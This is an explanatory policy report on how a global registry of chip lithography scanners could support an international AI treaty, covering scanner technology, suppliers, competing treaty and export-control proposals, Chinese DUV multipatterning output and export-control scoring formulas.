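# Designing a global registry of lithography tools for an AI treaty

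## What lithography scanners do and why a treaty might list them

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon when a factory makes chips. It works much like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. Every modern processor passes through such machines many times, and the processors that train and run large AI models depend on the most precise scanners, which very few companies can build. That makes scanners a natural thing to count under an international treaty limiting AI. Under a registry, each state would declare every scanner it has that could make AI chips, and would then report whenever one is sold, moved or scrapped. No such registry exists, so most of the evidence on how one might work comes from arms control, nuclear safeguards and export controls.

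### How a scanner prints a layer

The pattern is on a plate called a mask, at four times its final size. According to ASML, the Dutch market leader, the machine shines light through the mask, and its optics shrink the image and focus it onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until the wafer is full. In a true scanner, the mask and wafer also move in sync during each exposure, so that a narrow strip of light sweeps across the pattern.

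After the scanner exposes a layer, other machines develop the coating and cut the pattern into the material below or lay new material down. The wafer then returns to the scanner for the next layer. According to ASML, this cycle repeats 100 or more times for a whole chip. Each layer must align with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres (the error is called overlay), so precise positioning matters as much as optics in a scanner.

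How fine a pattern can one exposure print? For a set of parallel lines, the usual measure is the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ stands for everything else about the process. The physical minimum for k₁ in a single exposure is 0.25. Engineers can print finer lines by shortening the wavelength or widening the cone, and the main classes of machine come from doing one or the other. The limits below use k₁ = 0.25, which working machines approach but do not reach. The DUV and i-line prices are rough averages for new machines.

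| Class | Wavelength | Highest usual NA | Limit for one exposure | Price, new | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV (extreme ultraviolet) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 (0.55 in the newest) | 10 nm (6 nm) | up to nearly $400 million | finest layers of leading processors and memory |
| Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | $70–90 million | fine layers; the finest ones where a fab has no EUV |
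| Dry DUV, 193 nm | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | $20–30 million | middle layers |
| Dry DUV, 248 nm | 248 nm | 0.93 | 67 nm | $10–15 million | coarser layers, older chips |
| Older machines (i-line) | 365 nm | 0.65 | 140 nm | about $5 million | coarsest layers, power chips, sensors |

Immersion machines have a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, where dry machines have air. Light bends less going into water than into air, so the optics can use a wider cone of light and raise NA above 1 without changing the wavelength.

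EUV scanners depart further from earlier designs. Air and glass both absorb light of 13.5 nm, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, a nozzle fires droplets of tin, a weak laser pulse flattens each one, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this some 50,000 times a second. The mask is also a mirror. Between mask and wafer there are six to eight more mirrors, according to the online reference *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, and each reflects around 70% of the light that reaches it, so only 6% to 12% of the light leaving the mask arrives at the wafer.

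An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is shipped in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). DUV machines are smaller and lighter because they have no vacuum chamber or tin plasma, but an immersion scanner is still the size of a room and hard to move.

### From scanner to AI chip

Finer printing puts more transistors on the same area of silicon, and each uses less energy to switch. An AI processor does vast numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, so extra transistors increase its computing power more directly than they do for most chips. Only some layers of a chip need the finest printing, chiefly the transistors and the first wires above them. According to ASML's product page, *EUV lithography systems*, its EUV machines print these foundation layers for the 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes,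 with a newer model for 2 nm. (A node is a label for a generation of chipmaking, no longer a measured length.) DUV machines print most of the other layers, so a chip that needs EUV also needs DUV, and a leading chip factory, or fab, runs several classes of scanner at once.

VerWey writes that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain EUV-printed layers, but chips without them can also run AI. The Netherlands has never let EUV machines go to China, and Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a congressional subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that China still could not make chips at 5 nm or beyond. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC runs a 7 nm production line with DUV machines, using several exposures or extra processing steps to print what one exposure cannot. This yields worse chips and fewer of them. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing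 Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from a think tank on AI policy, projects that China's output of AI chips in 2026 will be 1–2% of what US companies produce. McGuire wants tighter controls, and the briefing attributes much of the gap to existing ones, so neither is a neutral source on what the controls have achieved. But the basic point does not depend on either source. The best AI chips are made with EUV machines, and immersion DUV machines can make worse ones. Much of the argument over how broad a registry should be starts from this difference.

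Scanners are also only one part of a fab. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps and dozens of distinct machines, according to IAPS. Etching tools carve the pattern into the wafer, deposition tools build up films (sometimes one atomic layer at a time), implanters fire ions into the silicon, and inspection tools look for defects. An AI processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips placed beside it) and advanced packaging to join the two. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC dominates the packaging.

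A count of scanners therefore gives an upper limit on chip output, but not the actual output. Suppose, for illustration, that one EUV scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, or about a million exposures. If each finished wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the scanner can serve about 50,000 wafers a year. At 60 large AI processors per wafer, that is three million processors before losses to defects. Actual output could be anywhere from zero to three million, because the scanner may sit idle or print phone chips, half the processors may fail their tests, or the supply of memory may run out first. Still, the upper limit for one scanner is high enough that losing track of it would matter if whoever had it also had the rest of a fab.

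### Who makes scanners

ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It also makes every class of DUV machine, where it competes with two Japanese companies. Nikon sells immersion and dry scanners, and Canon sells 248 nm and 365 nm machines. China has its own makers, the best known being Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. McGuire judged in late 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing finer than 90 nm chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. He also cited an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. That estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a competitor, and China is working hard to catch up sooner.

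The cost of entry explains why so few companies make these machines. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on EUV research, on top of earlier work by American national laboratories, Japanese companies and Intel. Researchers first investigated imaging with EUV light in 1981. ASML shipped its first machines meant for production in 2013, and the first consumer devices with EUV-printed chips appeared in 2019. A newcomer has to reproduce the suppliers as well as the machine. By VerWey's account, about 5,000 suppliers provide the 100,000 parts of an EUV machine, and ASML makes only around 15% of it in-house. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, which it polishes so smooth that, in McGuire's comparison, a mirror enlarged to the size of the Earth would have no bump as high as two centimetres.

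Because only a handful of manufacturers sell these scanners, a treaty body (the international organisation that would hold the records) could compare states' declarations with the manufacturers' reported sales. The manufacturers often service the scanners too. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep operating its DUV scanners without ASML's servicing. If so, a state that hid a scanner for years would also need someone to maintain it in secret.

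### What a registry would be for

A registry would give inspectors something definite to look for, because nobody can print advanced AI chips in quantity today without a capable scanner. If the treaty body knows where every capable scanner is, anyone setting up a secret fab needs either a missing machine, which is no longer where the registry lists it, or an undeclared machine, which never entered the registry.

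With only a registry, inspectors would know where scanners are but not what they print. A declared scanner could stay at its recorded location and still print AI chips that nobody reports. Detecting this requires some check on what the fab produces, such as on-site inspectors or a count of wafers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, comes closest to answering how much a scanner registry would add to a treaty's other controls. It divides enforcement of an AI agreement into stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Controls on fabs help keep track of new chips, and the study treats them as secure for now because a covert fab able to make frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build. That could change if dangerous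 AI came to need less computing power, since simpler fabs would then suffice. Koopmanschap and Barten write that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside the chips would strengthen the controls, but they expect hidden data centres to become the weak point before hidden fabs do. On this view, a treaty that tracks chips well can do without a scanner registry at first, though the registry's value as a safeguard grows with time. The study covers only technical feasibility, not whether states would accept these measures.

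Three tasks are easy to run together here, and they call for different methods.

Companies declare their machines to their government, which passes the information on. Inspectors check the declarations by visiting fabs to confirm that the machines there match the records. These visits can reveal errors and missing machines, but inspectors could confirm every entry and still not know about a scanner that its owner never declared. Finding undeclared machines requires other sources, such as sales and shipping records, satellite images, intelligence, and informants.

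AI chips can be hard to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the rest, it could attribute about 1.1 million only to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Scanners should be easier to track because there are far fewer of them, each is a major purchase, and a working one needs a fab around it. A scanner in a crate is harder to find, since it draws no power and can be stored in any warehouse.

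### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no agreement between governments obliges a state to declare AI chips or the machines that make them. In September the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its modest agenda is to share testing methods and set up a channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen in November, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his account and adds that Washington had tightened China's access to advanced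 AI chips that same week, and that the two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The American position is far from that, and at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety of frontier AI, in September, the White House science adviser warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

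## What supporters and critics say about listing the machines

Most of the argument over listing scanners comes from researchers and think tanks, nearly all of whom discuss it as part of larger plans, either to limit dangerous AI development everywhere or to keep China behind in AI development. Some would list only the scarcest machines, some would list every machine that makes AI chips, and some would track the chips and leave the machines for later. Export-control advocates would rather not sell China the machines at all. Some people hold two of these positions.

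### A short list of the scarcest machines

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty. They want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Their treaty would cap the size of AI training runs and move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. A technical body would coordinate inspections under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

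Under Article VI of the draft, the technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip factories and their key inputs, so that every new AI chip is monitored immediately and no unmonitored supply chain can develop. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If a monitored factory closed or switched to other work, the technical body would oversee the change before monitoring ended.

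In their notes on the article, the authors suggest starting with memory production, the making of logic chips and the steps that follow, along with "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". They think this is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. They expect such a chain to be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, though they acknowledge that China has an emerging one.

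The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, meaning they would be allowed unless there was a reason to refuse. A sale of equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would first assess whether the buyer might divert the machine or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last a few years, while a chip industry can keep producing for many. They worry most about a country that joins, builds up its fabs as a member in good standing, and then withdraws, because those fabs could keep making new chips after it left.

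The rule covers transfers within a member state as well as between members. With only two governments on the council, the United States could therefore stop a Chinese fab from buying a Chinese scanner, and China could stop an American fab from buying one from ASML.

Article VI also does not require a register of machines, although the article on data centres requires each member to file a regularly updated register of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist. The technical body could compile a list of machines from the sales it approves and the fabs it monitors, but it might never learn of a scanner that was already in a warehouse when the treaty began.

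The draft leaves much of the definition of "relevant hardware" to a later annex, which would be hard to write. Members could freely trade equipment for making non-AI chips, so the annex would have to distinguish it from equipment for making AI chips. AI chips themselves are easy to identify by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but scanners are hard to classify because the same machine can print AI processors one week and phone processors the next.

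Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) come closer to proposing a register in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and an international body to keep a list of regulated chipmaking items, collect declarations from the firms that make and use them, and audit supply chains. The top tier of the list includes EUV scanners, chip-design software, implantation and inspection tools, and key optics and lasers from suppliers such as Zeiss. Lower tiers cover masks, specialty gases and packaging equipment. The items are given as examples and DUV scanners are not named, so the list is narrow on lithography, though it covers much of the rest of the fab.

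They would track these items with barcodes or radio tags, audits and site visits, much as American law makes companies trace minerals from conflict zones. These methods suit some items better than others. Inspectors can visit a scanner, which stays in one place for years, but a gas gets used up, so they can only compare what went in with what came out.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that an inspector who finds an EUV machine learns roughly what kind of chips a fab can make, and that the number of machines limits how many it can make. They add that the obvious way to evade a count of scanners is to hide some of the manufacturing capacity.

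Even a registry of EUV machines alone would have been useful in 2026. The US commerce secretary told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, and ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Inspectors could have checked ASML's machines against the registry one by one to see whether any was missing.

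### A longer list, with checks behind it

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether governments could check compliance with an AI treaty with methods already used in nuclear arms control. In an appendix, he imagines a treaty under which each state would declare to an international organisation its cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. The state would give each item's location, technical specifications and unique identifier, and keep this information current. He presents the example to show that the checking could be done, and states that it is not a policy suggestion.

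Baker does not specify which types of equipment would count. But the wording covers more than a list of EUV machines would, because it defines equipment by the chips it makes. If a treaty treated China's 7 nm AI chips as cutting-edge, the immersion DUV scanners that print them would belong on the list.

He lists the machines in order to close off secret production, which he thinks could happen in three ways.

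The simplest way to cheat is for a fab to declare all its machines and under-report what they make. Baker would put sensors on the machines or their power supply to record how much the machines run. Inspectors would look for purchases of more material than the declared output needs, and would watch the fab's exits around the clock for undeclared shipments of chips. Scher and colleagues describe a precedent for watching exits. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants. A registry helps only a little against this kind of cheating, by showing inspectors where to fit the sensors and giving them an upper limit to compare with the readings.

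A fab could also hide extra machines on a declared site. Inspectors would search the production areas for unlisted machines and compare the building with its declared plans to find any secret rooms. They would also track the fab's purchases and check what enters the site, including machine parts. The registry is most useful in this case, because a scanner with no entry is a violation as soon as an inspector sees it, and nobody has to prove what it printed.

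The third way is to build a whole fab in secret. Baker proposes that governments use satellites and other intelligence to look for the construction. The treaty body would watch suppliers' sales for orders that match no declared fab, and could demand a visit to a suspicious site at short notice. The registry helps indirectly, because such a fab could use only missing or undeclared machines.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of AI chips, some at fabs and some at data centres, and tentatively rates the whole system highly reliable. The layers are not fully independent, since several need the host government to let inspectors in. His cost estimate assumes that inspectors can measure a fab's output without interrupting production, and he notes that costs could be much higher if they cannot.

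He is more persuasive about the scale of inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs. A treaty body could visit all of these fabs several times a year and still carry out fewer inspections than the IAEA.

His reading of nuclear history also somewhat supports the shorter list. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and he recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers let governments close the gaps quickly. Under that approach, a treaty could begin with EUV machines, provided that governments could add the next class without negotiating a new treaty.

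### Tracking the chips first

Koopmanschap and Barten believe that hidden data centres will defeat a treaty before hidden fabs do. They reach this view by imagining that dangerous AI needs less and less computing power, and asking at each step which control fails first.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure computing power in H100s, an Nvidia AI processor. A data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the facility fits in a 12-metre container. They cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is trying to hide it. They argue that a secret fab would always be bigger and easier to find than the data centres that matter at the same level of computing power.

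In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubt that a treaty could safely exempt data centres with only hundreds or low thousands of chips, because algorithms are improving and developers are learning to spread training across several sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten put chips first but also cover the machines. They would follow each new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, halt production at any fab where this is impossible, and presume against selling chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the system. One attraction of starting with chips is that a chip registry is easy to begin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one that could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). A scanner registry would be at least as easy to begin, since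 ASML alone could report every EUV machine it has sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now, and this is the weak point in their argument. The assumption is plausible, given the hundreds of process steps involved, but they cite nothing for it and don't estimate how large such a fab would have to be. They also expect smaller and simpler fabs to suffice once a violation needs less computing power, but a smaller fab is not necessarily a simpler one. By rough arithmetic, if half the processors fail, making 10,000 working ones takes about 330 wafers, which is less than two days' work for the EUV scanner in the earlier example. Making fewer chips hardly changes which machines the fab needs. A secret fab becomes much easier only if worse chips will do, because then its owner can use older and more common machines.

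A cheater may not need a secret fab. Baker's other two routes both use a known fab. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on chip tracking to block those routes, and chip tracking assumes that inspectors can enter the fab and count the chips.

Their paper also compares eight published proposals and records which measures each one includes. The eight include those of Al Ramiah, Scher, Wasil and their colleagues, and the one by Scher and Thiergart, which alone lists up to a hundred measures. Baker's 2023 paper is not among them, though a later one that he led is. These are the counts for the measures closest to a scanner registry:

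| Measure | Proposals that include it, of eight |
|---|---|
| Registry of where AI chips are | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Inspections of fabs | 3 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |

The comparison has no row for a register of chipmaking machines, although Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one in a paper that Koopmanschap also co-authored. Its counts are also approximate. For example, it leaves Al Ramiah and colleagues out of the row for chip registries, even though their paper describes a central database of each chip's owner and location. The comparison is enough to conclude that authors in this field think far more about chips than about the machines that make them, but not that they considered a machine registry and rejected it.

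### Refusing to sell

Export-control advocates such as Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (2026) have a different aim, which is to protect the American lead in AI. *The Lithography Loophole* argues that lithography is the best place to do this because no other part of the chip supply chain is so concentrated. The loophole in the title is that China cannot buy EUV machines but has bought several hundred immersion DUV scanners, which its fabs use to make AI chips.

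Fedasiuk and Torres recommend three measures. Regulators would judge a scanner by what it can do, measured by properties such as wavelength, aperture and overlay, instead of by what the buyer says it will make. The United States, which now relies heavily on a list of named companies, would by default block sales of capable scanners to anyone in China. It would also press its allies to stop ASML from servicing such scanners already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. If the Dutch and Japanese governments refused, Washington could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, though Fedasiuk and Torres call this a last resort.

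Some supporters of controls on the machines acknowledge that ASML would lose revenue, relations with the Netherlands would suffer and China would probably retaliate. They also accept that China could try to buy a scanner in parts and assemble it at home, but they argue that this is much harder than buying a whole machine. They therefore think controls on whole machines should come first and controls on vital parts later.

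Denying China the machines has one advantage over any registry: it does not depend on China's consent or honesty. A state can misuse a registered machine the day after it leaves the treaty, but not a machine it never received. Scher and colleagues have much the same fear about equipment sales, and their draft also includes a presumption against selling to states outside the treaty.

But denial works badly on machines that have already been delivered. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves report that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal deal on lithography exports in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their controls to the relevant DUV machines until September 2024. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to urgently take all three measures at once. Negotiators of a registry should worry about stockpiling too, because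 long public talks would give states time to buy scanners and hide some before the first inventory.

Cutting off servicing would also make a registry harder to run. Maintenance visits by ASML's engineers are a regular check on where the machines are. If the visits stopped, some scanners would break down, and outsiders would know less about the rest.

Some calls for denial concern buyers outside China. In the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, who co-wrote the study that puts chips first, argued that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, an editorial in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, Van Gerven (2026) called their concerns justified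 but replied that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI.

The reply applies more strongly to Fedasiuk and Torres. Their export controls would slow China's AI companies and leave American ones free to build whatever they like, as intended. A treaty that limits AI also has to bind the country in the lead, which export controls cannot do. But governments may never agree to van Gerven's alternative, and until they do, some of them can impose export controls on their own.

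The choice of which machines to list is also political. Since the Dutch do not allow EUV sales to China, a list of EUV machines alone would place heavy obligations on Taiwan, South Korea and the United States and almost none on China. Adding immersion scanners would place more of the burden on China, because Chinese customers bought 70% of those ASML sold in 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. Beijing would probably prefer the shorter list and Washington the longer one.

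### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about aims, and no evidence will settle it. Much of the rest depends on factual questions that can be answered but haven't been yet.

*How much do the chips from older scanners matter?* Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China's output is a tiny fraction of the American-led industry's but still regard it as a threat. Its importance for a treaty depends on the treaty's limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and even a tiny share of Chinese production would be enough to build a great many clusters of that size. A treaty that covered only the very largest training runs could work with far more capacity unlisted.

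It is unclear whether anyone could run a secret fab, or how good its chips would be. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier chips is impossible today, while Baker plans for the possibility. An engineering estimate of the floor area, power and staff needed for the smallest workable fab would help more than further argument. It should cover 7 nm chips as well as the most advanced ones, since a secret fab would probably start with whatever machines its owner could get.

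The case for a registry depends partly on how long a scanner keeps working without its maker's servicing. If it lasts only a year or two, cutting off servicing would be a powerful tool, and a missing machine would soon stop being a danger. If Chinese engineers can keep ASML's DUV scanners running indefinitely, cutting off servicing achieves less, and knowing where each machine is matters more.

The usefulness of counting a declared fab's scanners depends on whether inspectors can measure the fab's output without stopping production or learning its secrets. If they can, the count adds little beyond a cross-check. Otherwise, it may be the best upper limit they have on that output.

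Hidden chips are the bigger problem at first. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may be unaccounted for, and a cheater could use those at once, without any scanner. But chips wear out and become outdated. If they last only a few years, as Scher and colleagues assume, most of today's hidden chips would be of little use by the early 2030s, and a cheater would then need a source of new ones. A state willing to pay high electricity bills could run old chips for longer. Even so, scanners matter more the longer a treaty lasts, and listing them at the start would be easier than tracing them ten years later.

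## What an older scanner can print, and how to record it

A registry of EUV machines alone makes sense only if the chips from older scanners are too few or too poor to matter. Immersion DUV scanners cannot print the finest layers of a modern processor in one exposure, but fabs have long known how to print them in several. TSMC's first 7 nm chips, in 2018, had no EUV layers. If a treaty covers DUV machines, each record has to include what the scanner can do, which depends partly on the fab where it is installed.

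### Printing finer lines than one exposure allows

For an immersion scanner at its physical limit, the half-pitch formula (k₁ × λ / NA) gives:

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

The full pitch is twice this, or about 72 nm. A single exposure therefore can't print the closest wires in a typical 7 nm chip, which have a pitch of around 40 nm, or the fins (thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors), which have a pitch of around 30 nm.

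The simplest way round this is to split the pattern between two masks, each with every other line. The fab prints and etches the first set at a pitch of 80 nm, then prints the second set in the gaps, for a final pitch of 40 nm. This works only if the second set lands halfway between the lines of the first, leaving 20 nm gaps between 20 nm lines. With an overlay error of 2.4 nm, the gaps on either side of a line are 17.6 and 22.4 nm, an error of 12%. With an overlay error of 1.5 nm, they are 18.5 and 21.5 nm. Overlay matters as much as resolution when a fab splits patterns.

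Fabs can avoid some of this by letting the first set of lines position the second. They print one set, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original lines. Two walls of film remain where each line stood, which halves the pitch without a second exposure. Repeating the trick on the walls halves it again. Starting from 72 nm, double patterning reaches a pitch of 36 nm and quadruple patterning 18 nm:

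smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × λ / (NA × n), where n is 1, 2 or 4

The walls are long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into a circuit, and each cut has to line up with the walls.

By the same formula, a dry 193 nm scanner could reach a pitch of 26 nm with quadruple patterning, which is finer than a 7 nm chip needs. In practice, overlay, yield and cost set the limits. Every division of the pitch adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measuring steps, and each step can spoil chips. If 40 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, the fab would lose about a third of its output. The extra patterning also takes more scanner time. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

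### What Chinese fabs have made this way

Anyone who buys a chip can cut it open and measure its wires under an electron microscope, so the evidence on how finely SMIC can print is fairly good. SMIC sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports on an analysis of a later SMIC process, N+3. N+3 packs transistors at least as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV. Its closest wires are closer together than those of 18A, one of Intel's most advanced processes. But its transistor density is well below 18A's, and its performance and efficiency fall short of modern processes.

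Yields are much less certain, because you can't tell from a finished chip how many others failed. For SMIC's 5 nm process, Fedasiuk and Torres give a yield as low as 20% and a cost 40–50% above TSMC's. Their source is a trade news site's report from March 2025, when SMIC was still developing the process. The two figures are also hard to reconcile unless the cost is per wafer. If 80% of TSMC's chips work and only 20% of SMIC's do, SMIC gets a quarter as many good chips from a wafer that costs about 45% more, so each good chip costs nearly six times as much.

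Estimates of volume start from the number of scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024, and that each could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. They conclude that these scanners could support several million 7 nm-class wafers.

This looks optimistic. By their account, a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the 12 or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on a DUV machine. If every step ran on an immersion scanner and those 12 layers took four exposures each, a wafer would need 116 exposures, and 90 scanners running continuously could process 1.9 million wafers a year. Dry scanners would handle some of the layers, which would raise the number of wafers, but downtime would reduce it.

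Even so, 1.9 million wafers is far more than China needs for its AI chips. Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's target for 2026 at 1.6 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips). With 60 dies per wafer and a yield of only 20%, that takes about 133,000 wafers. China has several hundred immersion scanners, and 13 of them running half the time could print all of those wafers at 116 exposures each.

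Scanners therefore probably don't constrain China's output of AI chips, but that output is clearly limited. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe chip designers queuing for SMIC's few 7 nm-class lines. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), so it has little to spare elsewhere. Most of China's immersion scanners are presumably busy with older kinds of chip, and the 7 nm lines may be short of other tools or have poor yields.

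Huawei's sales are a poor measure of SMIC's output. Huawei reportedly shipped about 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but most used silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect.

These estimates could be wrong by a factor of several, but a dozen or so immersion scanners would still be enough to make a large supply of AI chips if the rest of the fab worked. A registry that included these scanners would have to be accurate to within a few machines.

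Some of the scanners in China may also perform better now than when ASML delivered them. Fedasiuk and Torres, citing a Financial Times report from December 2025, write that ASML shipped the machines legally and that Chinese fabs obtained upgrades afterwards. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, also describes Chinese chipmakers enhancing older immersion scanners. Both publications argue for tighter export controls. They are reasonable evidence that upgrades happen, but neither gives measurements of a machine before and after an upgrade, so they don't show how much the upgrades improve performance.

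### How control lists score a scanner

Export-control lists already rely largely on the kind of capability test that Fedasiuk and Torres call for, and a treaty could borrow the lists' definitions.

The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) covers scanners that use light shorter than 193 nm, which includes all EUV machines. It also covers any scanner with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less, calculated as follows:

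minimum resolvable feature size = K × wavelength / maximum numerical aperture

This is the resolution formula with a fixed number, K, in place of k₁, which varies from one process to another. Because K is the same for every machine, the result is a score rather than a measurement of what any fab prints, and the choice of K determines which machines pass.

The European text set K at 0.35, as did the American list until November 2023, when a new rule lowered its K to 0.25 and left the threshold at 45 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had published the rule that October.

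| Scanner | Score with K = 0.35 | Score with K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 193 nm, NA 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| Dry, 193 nm, NA 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Dry, 248 nm, NA 0.93 | 93 nm | 67 nm |

With K at 0.35, a 193 nm scanner would need a numerical aperture of 1.5 to reach 45 nm. A water-immersion scanner cannot achieve that, because its aperture cannot exceed water's refractive index of about 1.44. The old formula therefore missed every water-immersion scanner, including ones that could make 7 nm chips. With K at 0.25, an aperture of 1.07 is enough, so the 45 nm line separates immersion scanners from dry ones. The bureau's introduction to the rule explains the new overlay limits but does not mention K.

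The day after the bureau published the rule, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that it covered equipment for chips "on a 45-nanometre node or less". The rule's 45 nm threshold is a calculated feature size, not a node, and a scanner with a calculated size of 36 nm can make chips many generations beyond the 45 nm node. Pan also reported that ASML's chief executive had warned that the rule could affect shipments to China of the NXT:1980Di, one of the company's immersion models. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses the same model to explain how misunderstandings between Commerce Department officials and lithographers opened loopholes in earlier rules.

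The 2023 rule also added an overlay test for scanners with wavelengths of 193 nm or more. It uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one that the same scanner printed earlier. One band covers machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and another covers those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. A fab that sends a wafer through several scanners will usually get worse alignment than this, so the figure describes a machine at its best. That suits a registry, which needs an upper limit on each machine's capability.

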